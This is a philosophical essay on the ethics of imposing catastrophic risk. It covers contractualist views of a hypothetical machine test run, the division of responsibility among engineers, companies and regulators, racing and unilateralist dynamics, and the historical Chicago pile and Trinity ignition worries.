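Rüger objects that the ex ante view can depend too much on who knows what. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of thick glass. Someone must choose between one shot that will kill the hostage behind ordinary glass and 25 shots that will slightly disfigure the others. If everyone can see that Zeta is behind the ordinary glass, contractualists save her. If the boxes are opaque, the single shot gives each hostage only a 1-in-26 chance of dying. If disfigurement lowers the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, the single shot has an expected value of 9.62 for each hostage and the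 25 shots 9.52, so the ex ante view lets one person die to prevent 25 minor injuries. Rüger thinks that making the glass opaque should not change the choice. Yet all the hostages, if they cared only about their own prospects, would ask for the single shot, and it is hard to see on whose behalf one should refuse them.

### Smaller benefits and fewer beneficiaries

On the ex ante view, nobody has a complaint against the original test run, because everyone's 1.25-in-a-million chance of being saved is greater than their one-in-a-million chance of being killed. If starting the machine is better for everyone than any alternative, Frick's argument even implies that the director must start it. Bostrom uses the same kind of reasoning in his life-expectancy model.

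Now suppose the machine saves no lives but saves everyone $20 by making phones cheaper. At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million risk of death is equivalent to losing $10. Everyone still gains on balance, so again nobody has a complaint on the ex ante view. For the machine that causes separate deaths, this means accepting about 8,000 deaths to make phones cheaper. If the director knew the victims' names, contractualists would forbid it. A billionaire who would hardly notice $20 might still object to the risk, but a poor person for whom $20 buys a week's food could object more strongly to losing the money.

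In a third version, only the 1,000 people who developed the machine benefit, each gaining $10 million, while everyone else faces the risk. The total gain is $10 billion and the total burden on everyone else, at $10 each, is about $80 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the run. A simple ex ante comparison permits it, because each developer would lose $10 million if it were forbidden and each outsider bears a risk worth only $10. The rule against adding up complaints, which was meant to protect Bob from the crowd, here favors the 1,000 developers at the expense of everyone else.

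Contractualists can resist this result. Endörfer reports Yunmeng Cai's argument that people may reject a risk if a similar benefit is available with less danger, so the developers would at least have to take every reasonable precaution. Rahul Kumar adds that people may object to how others treat them as well as to what they stand to lose. For example, nobody may fire a gun at a stranger's legs, even with full compensation guaranteed. Outsiders could similarly object that the developers are using them unfairly. This is plausible, but Kumar also accepts that airlines may fly over people who never fly, so a lack of benefit is not enough to make a risk unfair. The developers' unchecked power over everyone else better explains what is wrong here.

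Frick's own theory has a problem when one person's complaint is very strong. In another of his cases, a company can either pay to rescue a trapped miner, Jones, or spend the money on safety measures that would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 percent for each of 100 other miners. The safety measures would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones, who faces certain death. If there were 1,000 other miners, the same reasoning would still favor rescuing Jones, even though the safety measures would save 20 lives on average. Frick thinks this goes too far at some such number, and he then allows total well-being to override the contractualist answer.

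The test run shows why Frick needs that exception. Suppose the machine would save only one known patient, who would otherwise certainly die. Everyone else can complain only of a one-in-a-million chance of death, so the patient's complaint is a million times stronger. If the risk of killing everyone were 10 percent, the patient's complaint would still be ten times stronger. Unless killing people is more than ten times worse than failing to save them, the simple ex ante comparison would then favour the patient over 800 million expected deaths. Rüger objects that Frick's exception is ad hoc and that defenders of the ex post view could use the same one.

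### What the people harmed can claim

Endörfer argues that the ex ante view also gives the wrong answer about compensation. In the example, ten million people live under flight paths but never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit by debris from a plane, so about ten will be hit. One of them, an Amish farmer named Jeb, loses his left arm. An airline could pay $500,000 to each person it injures, or pay all ten million people $0.50 in advance and the injured nothing more. Both schemes cost about $5 million.

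The two schemes are equally good beforehand for a person who cares only about expected value, and the one with the advance payment becomes better if that payment rises to $1. On the ex ante view, nobody could then reasonably reject a scheme that gives Jeb a dollar for his arm. Endörfer calls this callous. Defenders might answer that people fear being left without help or dislike risking large losses, but he replies that a somewhat larger advance payment would make up for that too.

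Others might say that everyone has a separate duty to help Jeb. If the duty covers only emergency care, Endörfer still finds the result callous. If it requires help equal to full compensation, the ex post view can permit air travel too, so the ex ante view loses its main advantage. This seems right about Jeb, because a fair price for a risk may not be enough for someone who has suffered the harm.

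The ex post view deals with Jeb more easily. It lets people carry on a useful but dangerous activity if they properly compensate those it injures and the cost is not too high. But no payment can make up for death, so Endörfer permits an activity that is expected to kill people only if the benefits to others are comparable. Ambulances may run red lights, even though they will sometimes kill a pedestrian, because more people would die if they had to wait.

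By that standard, the machine that causes separate deaths may run to save 10,000 lives, since about 8,000 people will die instead of 10,000, but not to make phones cheaper. Endörfer accepts that his view is demanding and suggests, for example, that planes perhaps should not fly over residential areas if they are expected to kill someone there. Such a demanding view is easier to accept for a new machine, which people can do without, than for roads and flights they already rely on.

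### One catastrophe or thousands of separate deaths

On the ex ante view, there is no moral difference between the test run and the machine that causes separate deaths, because each person's complaint depends only on their own risk, which is the same in both cases. Whether a person would die alone or along with everyone else matters only if it affects something they care about, such as whether their children outlive them.

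The ex ante view can favour risking a larger disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person will die with a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people will. Some cautious people prefer the first because they especially want to avoid a disaster, even though its expected deaths are twice as high. The ex ante view requires choosing the second, since the lone person faces a risk 100 times greater than anyone in the group of fifty.

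The ex post view may be more lenient about catastrophe than about the separate deaths. Endörfer gives a possible harm its full weight only if it is foreseeable, meaning that at least one person is almost certain to suffer it. Below that threshold, he says, even ex post contractualists might discount the harm by its probability. The separate deaths meet the threshold, but the test run does not, because it has only a one-in-a-million chance of killing anyone.

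He also proposes a formula: a harm is foreseeable if each of *n* people faces a risk of roughly 1/*n*. For 8 billion people, that risk is 1 in 8 billion, and the test run's is 8,000 times higher. By this formula, the test run's deaths are foreseeable, although they almost certainly won't happen. The formula works only when people's risks are largely independent, and they aren't in a catastrophe that kills everyone together.

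The table assumes that ex post contractualists discount unlikely harms by their probability.

| What the machine provides | Ex ante, either machine | Ex post, separate deaths | Ex post, single catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lives saved at random | Permitted | Permitted, because fewer people die | Permitted |
| $20 for everyone | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| $10 million for each of 1,000 developers | Permitted, unless unfair treatment counts | Forbidden | Permitted, unless unfair treatment counts |

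It seems perverse to forbid a cheaper phone that kills 8,000 people but permit one that risks killing everyone, when the expected deaths are the same. An ex post contractualist could avoid this result by giving a possible death the same weight however unlikely it is, but would then have to forbid everyday acts such as making toast, which carry a tiny chance of killing someone.

Other versions of contractualism help only a little. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. Everyone would then have some complaint about the test run even if nothing went wrong, though a weak one if the danger were brief. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues for discounting complaints by the objective risk instead of the risk judged from what people know. On this view, if the separate deaths depended on a rare gene, the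 8,000 victims would have full complaints from the start, because their deaths would already be certain. But if some unknown law of physics determined whether the test run was deadly, either everyone or nobody would have a full complaint, and the director could not tell which.

Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, likewise argues that people typically have only very weak claims to efforts to prevent catastrophes, on both the ex ante and the ex post view. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation) also concludes that contractualists should not put existential risk first. Both arguments are about whom to help. A person's claim not to have a catastrophe imposed on them may be stronger than their claim to protection from one, but under contractualism it still gains no weight from the fact that billions of others have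 the same claim.

### Whether contractualism can explain why extinction is worse

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), considers four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and involve psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, because only those give somebody a personal complaint. On this view, the test run could be wrong only because of what it might do to people now alive, and the voluntary extinction that Narveson imagined might wrong nobody if it caused no distress.

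Scanlon and Frick also hold that nobody has an interest in being brought into existence. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that contractualists can attribute claims to possible future people. They argue that if a good life is valuable to the person who lives it, it must serve some interest of that person, and that people overlook this interest when they consider a future in which the person never exists.

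Even if Beard and Kaczmarek are right, future people would not affect contractualist reasoning the way they affect expected value, because a contractualist may not add up their claims, however many of them there could be. Each would have, at most, a complaint about a one-in-a-million chance of losing a life, much like that of a person alive today. Including them would add to the number of complaints against the test run without making any single complaint stronger.

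A contractualist who thinks extinction is especially bad therefore needs a reason from outside the theory. Rüger's charge that such additions are ad hoc is weaker here than in the case of the miners, because Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what people owe to one another. The end of art, science and every later generation could be a terrible loss even if nobody was owed their continuation. But then the director has to weigh that loss against the 10,000 people who need the machine, and contractualism provides no method for doing this.

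## How responsibility divides among developers, companies and regulators

In the example so far, one director decides whether to start the machine. In practice, a dangerous machine needs designers, money, a safety report and usually a permit, and each person who provides one of these can say that the others are responsible.

Suppose a company owns the laboratory, and its chief executive orders the run instead of the director. An engineer designed the control unit, which several colleagues could have designed equally well. A safety researcher calculated the one-in-a-million risk and signed the report that the regulator requires. An investor supplied a tenth of the money, which others would gladly have supplied. The regulator read the report and issued a permit. If starting the machine is wrong, it is not obvious which of these five people has done wrong, or how badly.

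### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he wrote that so many officials contribute to a government policy that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought that both responses distort the idea of responsibility and that it is better to ask what each official caused and chose.

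In *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a book reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem more narrowly. They say it arises when a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. The two definitions call for different remedies, because better records can help identify the individuals at fault only if there are any.

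Their book also distinguishes several kinds of responsibility, and one kind can be absent when others are present. For example, someone may have a duty to prevent the next accident even when no one is to blame for the last one.

### Cause, control and role

On a simple causal test, a person made a difference to the run if it would not have gone ahead without them. The run needed the executive's order, the researcher's signature and the regulator's permit, so each of these three people made all the difference. The engineer and the investor made none, because others would have taken their places. This result is odd for the engineer, whose control unit is part of the machine.

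The test of whether a person's act made a difference can clear everyone involved. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand (2023) discuss a case from the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour a dose of a chemical into a lake. Any two doses are enough to poison it, so the lake would have been poisoned whatever any one of them had done. Van de Poel and Sand nevertheless think that all three are equally responsible. They suggest asking instead whether the person's act would have made a difference in at least one possible situation, and they concede that this test may be too weak. It probably is, because even the acts of a company's canteen cook would make a difference in some possible situation.

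Control and knowledge seem a better guide to blame. According to van de Poel and Sand, people are blameworthy only for things within their control. This requires that they acted on their own capacity to respond to reasons and could reasonably be expected to realise what might result. It does not require that they could have prevented the outcome, so the engineer cannot escape blame merely by showing that the run would have happened anyway.

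This test is hard to apply to large organisations because they separate knowledge from power. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) observes that the people who know about a defect may lack the power to fix it, while those with the power may not know about it, though often they should. If ignorance were always an excuse, executives could avoid blame by not asking questions. Thompson answers that executives can be responsible without having foreseen a particular employee's mistake, because some kinds of failure are so common that any competent manager should guard against them. He also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. Perhaps no individual is responsible for all the damage from an oil spill, but somebody is responsible for skipping the usual precautions when drilling the well.

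Forward-looking responsibility depends mainly on a person's role. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, whose account van de Poel and Sand adopt, argues that someone responsible for achieving a result must at least make sure that some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process is still working, and change it if it is not. A safety researcher who does all this has met the obligation even if an accident follows.

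| | Causal contribution | Control and knowledge | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Designed a part that a colleague would otherwise have designed | Understands one part; can refuse the work or report faults | Make the part work and report its faults |
| Safety researcher | Signed a report that the run required | Knows most about the risk; can refuse to sign | Give an honest estimate to those who decide |
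| Chief executive | Gave the order | Can cancel the run; can demand any information | See that the whole machine is safe enough |
| Investor | Supplied money that others would have supplied | Knows the outline; can withhold money or press for changes | Few duties, unless the investor sits on the board |
| Regulator | Issued a permit that the run required | Can forbid the run; depends on the company for data | See that nobody makes an unsafe run |

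The executive does badly on all three tests. The researcher's position depends most on which test is used, because the researcher's signature may have been causally decisive even though the work was honest and the researcher had no power over how others used it. Control and knowledge should count most in assigning blame, because it is unfair to blame people for what they could not have known or avoided. Roles matter more for prevention, since somebody has to act before anyone has done anything wrong.

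But companies write their own job descriptions, which can leave gaps. The engineer checks one part and the researcher one calculation, and it may be nobody's job to ask whether a single fire could disable both safeguards. Thompson would appoint named overseers to look for such defects in an organisation's structure, so that people know whom to blame if the defects remain. He admits that it is ironic to solve the problem of many hands by adding more.

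Overseers need to know who made past mistakes. Thompson criticises the 9/11 Commission for declining to assign individual blame. The commission wrote that "information was not shared" but did not identify who had failed to share it, so reformers could not tell which jobs to redesign.

### Why the shares need not add up to 100 percent

Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm. Holding an executive more responsible therefore doesn't leave less responsibility for everyone else, though people often talk as if it did. Suppose two assassins, acting independently, shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each is as responsible for the death as a lone assassin would have been, so if a lone assassin is 100 percent responsible, their responsibility adds up to 200 percent.

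Philosophers disagree about a variation in which it takes both bullets to kill the man. Zimmerman held that each assassin is still fully responsible, while others say that each is less responsible because each shot was only part of the cause. Even on the second view, the reduction depends on how much the shot contributed, so it would be the same if the other bullet had come from a gun that went off by accident.

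Involving more people in a decision does not in itself reduce each person's blame for it. An executive who signs a safety report containing a careless calculation is no less to blame because nine other people signed it too. A signatory who did less, knew less or had less power may be less to blame. There may also be no blame to assign, as when everyone took proper care and a fault that no one could have discovered caused the accident.

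Shares of compensation do have to add up to a fixed total. If the company, its insurers and the government together owe $80 billion for the separate deaths, whatever one pays reduces what the others owe. The picture of responsibility as a cake is probably appealing partly because people who divide a bill like this describe it as dividing responsibility.

### When a company is responsible

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be morally responsible in its own right if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand the evidence and judge its options, and has the control needed to choose between them. A company with a board, a safety department and the power to cancel the run seems to qualify.

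The best reason to treat "the company" as more than shorthand for the people in it is that a group can reach a judgment that none of its members holds. Suppose that three board members vote separately on each of the machine's three protections, and that the company starts the run if each protection wins a majority. If each member rejects a different protection, all three pass by two votes to one, and the company starts the run even though no member approves of all three.

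| | First safeguard works | Second safeguard works | Backup power works | Start the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Board member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Board member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A board's voting rule could lead a company to start a machine that every board member believes is unsafe. Pettit has argued that a group is sometimes responsible for an outcome even though no member is, which he calls a "problem of no hands". Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that such conclusions are drawn too quickly. That seems right about this board, since each member could see how the vote was going and could have objected, and somebody chose the voting rule.

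The gap is more plausible when bad procedures have built up over many years. One of Pettit's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that set sail with its bow doors open and sank, killing nearly two hundred people. The inquiry found failures of monitoring, design and safety procedure. Poor communication within the company made it hard to prove what any senior employee had known. Even so, individuals may be responsible for letting the company get into that state, just as a drunk driver who has little control at the moment of the crash is still to blame for drinking too much beforehand.

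Holding the company responsible should therefore add to individual responsibility without replacing it. Thompson does not object to sanctions on organisations, but he points out that blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each of them did. Its members also bear many of the costs of a penalty.

The company's responsibility for the test run matters only before the run begins. The company can pay for a second safety team or change the board's voting rule. Unlike an executive, it can also be bound by a promise long after everyone who made the promise has left.

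### The worker who makes no difference

In his book *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz rejects the engineer's best defence, that refusing would have changed nothing. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) explains his view that people who intentionally take part in a group's wrongdoing are accountable for what the group does, regardless of how much difference they make themselves. His main historical example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which about 8,000 airmen took part. The city would have burned even if any one of them had refused, so if people were accountable only for the difference they made, no ordinary crew member would be accountable for any of the destruction.

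Kutz relies on what he calls participatory intentions, which people have when they each do a part for the sake of something the group is doing. When one friend buys wine and another buys cheese for a picnic, each can say "we had a picnic", though neither produced it alone. Kutz applies the idea to an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. On his view, continuing to work with the company makes the engineer complicit, even if the engineer doubts its aims. Kutz also describes Miriam, a pacifist who does research in a university laboratory funded by the US Defense Department. Miriam says, "I only work in the lab", but Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

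Pauer-Studer thinks that Kutz relies too much on psychology, because some people can easily keep their work and their conscience apart. She asks instead whether a person's account of the job is coherent, given the institution's rules and aims. This test is useful for the safety researcher, who may say, "I only make the machine safer." That description is accurate if the company has delayed or cancelled runs because of safety reports. It is inaccurate if the company has never changed a plan and wants the researcher's signature only to obtain a permit, because the researcher's job is then to help get the machine running.

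Kutz's principle makes the engineer complicit only if the run is wrong, so it cannot help show that the run is wrong. It also does not determine how much blame the engineer deserves. Some philosophers add that Kutz gives up on causation too easily, since an airman can have helped to cause the fire even if it would have happened without him, just as each dose helped to poison the lake. A causal account also covers people who share no project, such as five rival laboratories that each add to the danger by running a dangerous machine.

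### The regulator and the permit

Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it. If so, an executive who starts an unsafe machine does something worse than a regulator who fails to notice the danger. But this distinction excuses a regulator less than a bystander, because a regulator's job is to prevent harm. A tourist who stays on the beach while somebody drowns may be guilty of very little, but a lifeguard who does the same has failed to do their job. Issuing a permit is also more than failing to act, because it removes a barrier that would have stopped the executive from starting the machine.

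Refusing a permit can also lead to deaths. A regulator who keeps the machine off prevents the company from saving 10,000 people, and so is not merely an onlooker when they die. The duty to prevent catastrophe therefore does not require refusing every application. The regulator has to find out how large the risk is, usually by relying on the company's data.

An executive who holds a permit may feel that the decision now belongs to someone else. The permit does matter morally. If the regulator answers to the public, the company no longer has unchecked power over the people it endangers. The permit may also be evidence that the technology is safe, but how strong that evidence is depends on how the regulator checked.

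Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the company's safety argument contains a serious flaw. If the regulator repeats the work with independent methods that would catch nine flaws in ten, and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 1 in 10,000. This is well within the 1-in-4,000 limit from the expected-value calculation for the test run. If the regulator only rereads the report, would catch one flaw in ten, and finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 1 in 1,100, so the permit barely strengthens the case for starting the machine.

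A second check can also make the people doing the first one less careful. If the company's researchers relax because the regulator will look at their work, and the chance of a flaw rises to 1 in 100, even the thorough regulator only brings it back to 1 in 1,000. Officials may also relax if they trust a company that has more experts than they do. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, a national commission described risky behaviour that neither senior managers nor government regulators had properly overseen, according to a newspaper account that Thompson quotes.

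A permit normally makes the regulator responsible as well as the company. It can make the executive less blameworthy, but only by giving them better reason to believe that the run is justified. It does not do this for an executive who has withheld a worrying result from the regulator, or for one who privately thinks the approval was a mistake, since the permit does not require the company to start the machine.

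### The replaceability argument

People who work on dangerous technologies often make the replaceability argument, which is that if they stopped, someone less careful would do the work instead. Unlike the engineer who says that taking part makes no difference, they are claiming that it makes the world safer, which would justify taking part if it were true.

Testing the claim means comparing the risk if the company takes part with the risk if it does not. Let *a* be the risk of extinction from the company's own run and *b* the risk from a rival's. Let *q* be the chance that the rival goes ahead if the company stays out, and *s* the chance that the rival goes ahead even if the company makes its run. For very small risks,

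risk if the company takes part ≈ *a* + *s* × *b*

risk if it stays out = *q* × *b*

Taking part lowers the total only if

*a* < (*q* − *s*) × *b*

A company that goes ahead to deter a rival reduces the total risk only if its own risk is smaller than the rival's risk multiplied by the reduction in the rival's chance of going ahead. Suppose the company's run carries a risk of one in a million, the rival's carries three in a million, and the rival is 90 percent likely to go ahead if the company stays out. The company's run would then have to lower that likelihood to below about 57 percent.

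| How the rival responds to the company's run | Total risk if the company takes part | Total risk if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 1 in a million | 2.7 in a million |
| Is 80 percent likely to go ahead | 3.4 in a million | 2.7 in a million |
| Is certain to go ahead, so as not to fall behind | 4 in a million | 2.7 in a million |

A company that argues "someone else will do it anyway" therefore has to show both that *q* is high and that *s* is much lower. If the rival will go ahead whatever the company does, the company's own run just adds more risk, unless its work also makes the rival's machine safer.

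The engineer should be compared with the colleague who would take over the job. If the two are equally careful, the argument gives a reason to think that leaving would not help, but it does not justify staying. If the colleague's control unit would instead raise the overall risk from 1 to 1.1 in a million, the engineer prevents 800 expected deaths by staying, which is a strong reason to keep the job.

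Good evidence for the argument would show that the rival has the money and skill to proceed soon and has a worse safety record. It would also show what happened when companies entered or left the field in the past, since new entrants may have displaced others or just intensified the race. A company that sincerely relies on the argument should also be able to say in advance what would make it stop, such as the rival's withdrawal.

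One objection to the argument that others will go ahead anyway is that everyone in a race can use it. Suppose that five laboratories would each prefer that nobody run the machine, but each expects the others to run it. All five go ahead, each with a one-in-a-million risk of killing all eight billion people, and together they cause 40,000 expected deaths. Each laboratory's prediction was correct only because the others made it too. The laboratories also can't all be right that a less careful one would take their place, because no laboratory is less careful than the least careful one.

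AI Impacts' short research note *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains why it is tempting to believe that someone else would deploy a dangerous model anyway. In one example, a developer thinks a new model has a 1 percent chance of being the one that threatens humanity. The developer values humanity's future less than ten times as much as their own career, which cancelling the project would badly damage. The risk then counts for less than a tenth as much as the career. If the developer also thinks it 90 percent likely that someone else would deploy an equally dangerous model, the risk seems to count for less than a hundredth as much.

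The estimates are also easy to bias. In the example of the single rival, the company's run reduces the total risk only if it lowers the rival's chance of going ahead by more than 33 percentage points. Nobody can measure that reduction precisely, and the person estimating it may have a salary, a reputation and a long-held ambition that depend on the answer. The estimate could still be correct, but this conflict of interest is a good reason to have an outsider make it.

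The comparison can also leave out options. A reader commenting on the online essay *On extinction risk over time and AI* notes that a single AI laboratory has little power to pause development worldwide unless it works with the other capable developers, and that many people end the argument there because they assume such cooperation is infeasible. A company that says it would rather nobody built the technology should at least try to bring that about. It can consistently campaign for a ban while preparing to compete, but if it opposes every ban because it thinks competition is inevitable, it helps make competition inevitable.

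People who believe in rights also object that other people's wrongs do not justify one's own. If several people are planning to murder Bob, nobody else may shoot at him with a less accurate gun, even if that would make the others give up. Defenders of the argument compare the company to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would probably die without it. This comparison is better than the one with murder, because the company does not aim at anyone's death and its run might lower each person's risk. But surgeons may operate without consent only in an emergency, on a patient who cannot be asked, whereas the people the company endangers are able to give or refuse consent.

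The force of the rights objection depends on the theory of rights behind it. If a large enough benefit can override a right against risk, lowering everyone's chance of death may well be enough. Even Hans Jonas, who forbade wagering humanity's existence to improve its condition, allowed an exception for averting a supreme evil, and a much more dangerous run by someone else could qualify. These justifications all depend on the estimates being right. A company that merely leaves the total risk unchanged has no benefit to set against the rights it infringes.

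### The unilateralist's curse

A race is not the only way in which several careful groups can produce a bad result. Suppose that five laboratories each have the machine, and that all of them care only about the common good. The run would in fact do more harm than good, but each laboratory has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. Each holds back with probability 0.9, so the chance that all five hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59 percent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

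1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

or 41 percent. With *N* laboratories and a chance *p* of error, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For twenty laboratories, the result is 88 percent.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everybody, and the larger the group, the further that member's estimate is likely to be from the truth. Similarly, the highest bidder at an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

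Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people who can act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. They call this duty the principle of conformity. People could pool their evidence, or each could demand a larger expected benefit before acting, on the assumption that everyone else has judged the project more harshly. If they still disagree, they should defer to the law or a majority vote, though they may keep their own opinions. If the five laboratories voted, a majority would approve the harmful run only if at least three made the same mistake, which has a probability of about 0.9 percent.

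The principle also bears on the replaceability argument. A company that wants to go ahead after four capable rivals have studied the machine and declined should take their restraint as evidence that it has missed something. Rivals' decisions to go ahead would be much weaker evidence that the machine is safe, because they may be acting only out of fear of one another.

The 0.9 percent figure assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same flawed report, they will all be wrong, and voting will not help. Giving each group a veto biases decisions against going ahead. If a run would do more good than harm and each of five regulators has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly forbidding it, the chance that at least one does is again 41 percent. National law can also recreate the problem among countries, since the country that takes the most favourable view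 of a project is the most likely to permit it.

Another objection comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of the people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might not have improved the historical record, but they reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that modern scientists are less deferential than scholars once were. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, builds on their concession. Ellsberg's leak is also easier to defend than the test run, because it gave other people information they could judge for themselves, while a laboratory that starts the machine leaves them nothing to decide. A safety researcher who makes a hidden danger public is much closer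 to Ellsberg than to the laboratory.

Who votes also matters. Bostrom and colleagues mostly consider votes among those able to carry out the project, who are easy to identify, but they recognise that this can skew the result. A vote among the machine's owners would exclude groups that cannot run it only because they judged it too dangerous to build, along with nearly all of the 8 billion people at risk.

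## Decisions in nuclear and particle physics

Physicists have had to decide several times whether to start something that, as far as they knew, might destroy a city or the whole world. Their letters, memoirs and technical papers show who decided, what they knew, what risk they would accept and whom they told. Unlike the director of the test run, none of them had an exact figure for the risk.

### A reactor in Chicago

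In 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton was in charge of building the first nuclear reactor, a 20-foot pile of graphite and uranium. It was a step towards the atomic bomb, and Compton feared that German scientists were ahead. He had chosen a site in a forest about 25 miles from Chicago, but a strike delayed construction. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, suggested using a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's disused football stadium.

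Fermi calculated that the reaction would take some minutes to double in power, which left time to control it. According to the University of Chicago's *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction*, Compton checked the calculation carefully and told Fermi to go ahead. Compton did not tell Robert Hutchins, the university's president. He later wrote that he "assumed the responsibility" himself because Hutchins, who had trained as a lawyer, could not judge the hazard independently and would have had to refuse for the sake of the university's welfare. Compton thought that refusing would have been wrong.

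Neither reason justifies leaving Hutchins out. A president who cannot check a calculation can ask another physicist to check it. And if Hutchins had the authority to refuse, Compton should not have bypassed him just because he was likely to use it. Wartime secrecy is a better excuse, but Compton also left out people who already knew the secret. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that he had not told General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, or the committee that supervised the work. The committee was alarmed when it found out, but construction continued.

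Compton handled the physical danger better than the question of his authority to impose it. Dozens of smaller piles had tested the idea, and the finished reactor had control rods to stop a runaway reaction. On 2 December it ran as Fermi had predicted, producing about enough power for a light bulb. Compton could accept the blame for an accident in advance, but that gave him no right to accept the danger on behalf of the people of Chicago.

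### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic bomb would create temperatures never before reached on Earth. The heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air or hydrogen nuclei in the sea, releasing more heat. If the reaction spread, one test could kill everyone. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the discussions, took the problem to Arthur Compton. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) reports that Compton recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

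The group immediately did more calculations. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, writes that Hans Bethe, and later Emil Konopinski, showed that the atmosphere could not catch fire. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test.

A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses. The main loss is radiation from fast-moving electrons, which escapes easily because air is transparent. Where they were uncertain, the three physicists chose the more dangerous assumption, for example by supposing that nitrogen nuclei react very readily. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at extreme temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough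 air to those temperatures.

The report ends less confidently. Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the report mentions a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, and calls further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Kent, a physicist, still thinks the report refuted the danger fairly definitively. But the evidence may have been weaker at the time of the test. In October 1945, Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater then because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to stress the contrast with the earlier test.

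The test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Hours beforehand, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. The organisers were more worried about radioactive fallout, which rain could bring down on people living nearby. According to Carr, Groves had insisted on that date so that President Truman would know whether the bomb worked before negotiating with Stalin at Potsdam. When a storm arrived, the organisers delayed the test by 90 minutes, until the forecast was "possible but not ideal".

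About 144 soldiers stood ready to evacuate residents. The army had prepared two false press releases about an exploding ammunition dump, one of which mentioned poison gas to explain an evacuation. The people most exposed to the fallout therefore had no chance to object or leave beforehand.

Ord gives the physicists credit for taking seriously Teller's worry that the bomb could set the air on fire, and for having excellent scientists check it. He objects that secrecy prevented outside review, that scientists who wanted the bomb for their country were prone to motivated thinking, and that a handful of people in one country arguably had no right to decide for everyone that the checking was good enough. Secrecy explains the lack of public debate, but the project could have kept the secret and still assigned a second team to look for ways the air could burn.

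### Compton's three in a million

The best-known figure for the risk comes from a magazine interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959. As Nautilus retells it, Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance of igniting the air and sea was below three in a million. In Buck's account, the calculated chance was slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

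Probably no one calculated either number. Kent points out that the 1946 report contains no probability of catastrophe and nothing from which to derive one. When he asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe thought that giving odds made no sense because the conditions for ignition could not plausibly arise. He had been more guarded soon after the war, telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time magazine.

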